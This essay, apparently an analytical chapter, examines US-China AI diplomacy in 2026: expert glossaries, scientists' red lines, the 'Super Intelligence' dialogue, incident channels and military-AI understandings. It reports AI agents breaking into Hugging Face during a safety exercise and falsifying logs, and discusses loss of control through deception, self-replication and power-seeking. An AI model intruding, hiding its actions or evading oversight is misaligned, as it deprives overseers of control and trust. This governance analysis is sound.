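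## What the United States and China have agreed and left undefined

American and Chinese experts were discussing their fears about AI years before their governments did. In October 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing began an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, count 14 rounds up to June 2026. Diplomats call such talks Track II because the participants are experts and former officials who hold no government post. R. David Edelman, an American participant, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" and can use or ignore whatever the experts produce. He thinks the dialogue has lasted because the two sides share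 interests, despite not trusting each other.

### Two glossaries

Each team wrote its own glossary so that the other could see what it meant by its terms. Dong Ting of Tsinghua told China Daily that this could help "map out where our risk perceptions actually diverge". The first editions, published in 2024, dealt mostly with weapons, military command and the technology itself. At a round in Munich in February 2025, the teams exchanged 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

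The American and Chinese experts define "loss of control" differently. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American experts define it as a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because the system deceives them or improves itself. The Chinese experts write in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) that Chinese literature has no definition of the term for AI. They start from the ordinary meaning of control and count anything that falls short of it as a loss of control. They distinguish between people losing the ability to operate and manage the system and the system failing to follow set rules or human wishes.

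The first Chinese sense is close to the American definition, but the second is wider. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a website it was instructed to avoid, and its operators notice within minutes and shut it down. The agent broke the rules, so this is a loss of control in the second Chinese sense. It probably isn't one under the American definition, because people could still oversee the agent and stop it. If the two governments promised to report every loss of control, China might expect a report that the United States saw no reason to make.

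Definitions can also differ within one country. The American experts define a catastrophic risk as one that could permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a nation's population (nearly 70 million people in the United States) or make half of its infrastructure unusable. California's AI law uses the same term for an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

One entry comes close to describing threshold disagreement. The American experts define unintentional escalation as an increase in military activity that crosses a threshold "considered significant by one or more of the participants" when the state responsible did not mean to cross it or did not foresee doing so. This definition allows for a threshold that only one side recognizes, but it covers military activities, and a training run in a commercial data centre would not obviously count as one.

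The American glossary has no entry for AGI, superintelligence or automated AI research, and it stresses that none of its definitions is official. In the Tsinghua collection, Lu Chuanying describes AGI's technical path as ambiguous and its timing as unpredictable. Experts who agreed with him might reasonably hesitate to define AGI for their governments.

### Red lines proposed by scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, another unofficial group, brings together senior Chinese and Western scientists. At a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants including Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao signed a statement with five red lines. The red lines covered AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval and assistance, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers about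 any of this.

The first of these lines resembles Hendrycks and Khoja's example of a fleet of AIs engineering its successors, but the condition about human approval changes its meaning. A government that ordered its laboratories to automate AI research as fast as possible could claim to have respected the line if officials approved each new model and researchers still helped. That might reassure a rival that feared the systems would escape control, but not one that feared what the government would do with them. None of the five lines limits how far one state may get ahead of another.

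More than 200 prominent people, including scientists and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which was launched in September 2025. They asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. They gave examples of uses and behaviours that might be banned, but let governments choose. This made the appeal easier to sign, but left the hardest part of the work to the people least likely to agree on it.

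### From a failed meeting to a new dialogue

The first official talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, calls the Biden administration's effort "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome. But that November, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

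Sun Chenghao of CISS regards the 2024 understanding as a clear red line, but he also writes in the Tsinghua collection that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, and that the two sides therefore still have to identify red lines they can both accept. The two governments could agree that a human must control the weapon without agreeing on how much of the warning, analysis and planning a machine may do beforehand.

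Donald Trump and Xi revived the official talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese announcement of a new dialogue gave no details of its scope, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the two countries would set up a protocol to make sure "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". He also said that China was substantially behind the United States.

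Bessent's agenda suited a first meeting because terrorists and criminals threaten both governments, which can discuss them without describing what they fear from each other. The agenda matched the first two dangerous capabilities that Hendrycks and colleagues listed, cyberattack and virology. It left out the third, automated research, which could upset the balance between the two states.

The Chinese expert Xiao Qian, of CISS, called a sweeping framework unrealistic and preferred talks on narrow topics, including terminology, safety testing and a channel for incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two sides to exchange methods for evaluating models, but warned that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks the United States had defined alone. Her objection would apply to an American test for AGI, even a well-designed one.

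Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Chinese state, has proposed replacing a single red line with changing risk levels and a matching response for each. Like the graded levels discussed earlier, this would spare the two governments from settling where AGI begins. They would still have to decide which level applied at any given time, and the same disagreement could recur if each side made its own assessment.

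### "Super Intelligence" and "AI" in the September texts

Trump played down the prospect of limits on AI before Xi's visit to Washington in September. He wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and he claimed that China agreed. At the White House, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). On Monday of that week, Bessent had said the two sides were setting up a mechanism called the "U.S.-China AI Dialogue".

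The US government had changed the name by the end of the week. The White House announced the outcome late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese State Council published its version the next day. The table compares their passages on AI, which ChinaTechNews.com reproduces in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

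| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |
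| Capability threshold | None | None |

The two texts are nearly identical apart from the name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". In a more guarded reply, the Chinese foreign ministry said that China "respects the US side's wording" and neither confirmed nor denied that Xi liked the term, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Two days later, a ministry spokesman still called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as reported in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

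The difference does little harm as long as both governments treat the two terms as synonyms, but it would matter if they wanted to discuss superintelligence in the technical sense. A negotiator who proposed a limit on "super intelligence" would now have to explain that it did not cover ordinary AI such as chatbots and spam filters.

The dialogue also falls, unusually, under the two countries' trade consultations, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to China's Ministry of Commerce. The ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, said that the first session had already taken place. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports separately that the governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. If military and intelligence officials would advise on whether to sabotage a rival's project,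 the people best able to say where each state's danger point lies may not be taking part in the AI talks.

### What would count as an incident

Neither government has published a list of events that would oblige it to use the new channel. Experts interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, had different events in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

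The same incident could require a call under one of these tests but not under another. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the intrusion by falsifying logs. Had the platform been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required a call to Beijing. Chan's might not have, unless the intrusion did serious damage. The incident would have fallen into Sisson's category of unexpected behaviour during research, from which a rival is most likely to learn something about how capable a programme's systems have become.

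Triolo pointed out that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. That threshold would be much easier to negotiate than a danger point. A state that reports too many incidents faces some embarrassment and reveals some information, but a state that misjudges its rival's danger point may lose its project. The two governments could also start with a rough rule and correct it as cases came up.

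Even a well-defined channel would give a fearful state only part of the information it wants. It would help in the case that worries Xiao, where one side's malfunctioning agents look like an attack. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, likewise sees no clear way at present for either government to assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. A channel might also let a government ask about an unexplained failure in its own data centre before concluding that its rival had sabotaged it. But an AI programme can advance all the way to automated research without an accident, in which case there would be no incident to report.

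### Shenzhen

Before Trump's next meeting with Xi, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, his administration raised its expectations slightly. The Straits Times reports that Bessent expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge. Chan thought Trump's confidence that the United States was ahead made it easier for him to approve such discussions, but considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

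Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. In an interview with NBC, Trump said that both leaders were very concerned about AI and favoured at least minimal guardrails. Asked what these would involve, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to a Romanian account based on Reuters, *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. The same account describes a four-point declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin adopted in Shenzhen, covering strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations. AI was not among the listed subjects.

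Bessent reported a more specific result to CNBC. He said the two leaders agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a human involved. These rules differ, because a drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle by itself would break the rule on "any military decisions" but perhaps not the rule on major actions.

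Either rule also depends on what it means for a human to be involved. The American glossary defines meaningful human control as requiring operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons and to know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful. An officer who approves a machine's recommendations every few seconds is involved, but would fall well short of that standard. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine if there are no clear limits on which decisions belong to humans.

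VOA reported the following week that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. Without a text, outsiders cannot tell whether China would describe it the same way, or which of Bessent's versions the leaders accepted.

### A beginning, or a way around the question

The optimistic reading is that governments have to start with what they can agree on. They can ban a particular act, such as letting a machine launch a nuclear weapon, or set up a telephone line without measuring how capable the machine is. Hass has found that in the unofficial dialogue, several meetings that seemed to achieve nothing were followed by one that achieved a lot, and he expects the official talks to go the same way. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the dialogue could be a confidence-building measure, although he suspects that the September results were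 already close to the most the relationship could bear. Regular exchanges about incidents might also help each state earn the reputation for honesty that Fearon describes.

Sceptics can point out that every subject so far lets the two governments avoid discussing what they fear from each other. Rogue agents and terrorists threaten both countries. The understandings on nuclear weapons and military decisions cover how a state uses AI, whereas a danger point concerns what it is building. The United States could keep a human in charge of every weapon and still develop the superintelligence that Delaney expects China to fear, and China could do the same. Bessent said that the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", and he argued in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead. If Beijing's danger point is the size of that lead, the United States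 is holding these talks while pursuing a policy that would keep it past that point.

The sceptics are more convincing on the narrow question of the threshold. In seven years of unofficial talks and three summits in 2026, neither side has publicly told the other which AI development it would regard as intolerable, and Trump's answer to NBC suggests that the leaders did not try. This public record is weak evidence of what officials may have said in private. Silence may also suit both governments, since a government that names a danger point invites the other to move right up to it.

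The exchange on testing is the agenda item most likely to change this, because comparable test results would let each government check the other's progress against its own danger point without revealing that point. But Bessent spoke of testing models before their release. METR's review of Anthropic found that much of the recent acceleration showed up only in models the company had not released, and a laboratory might never release a model it used solely to build its successor, so pre-release testing could miss it.
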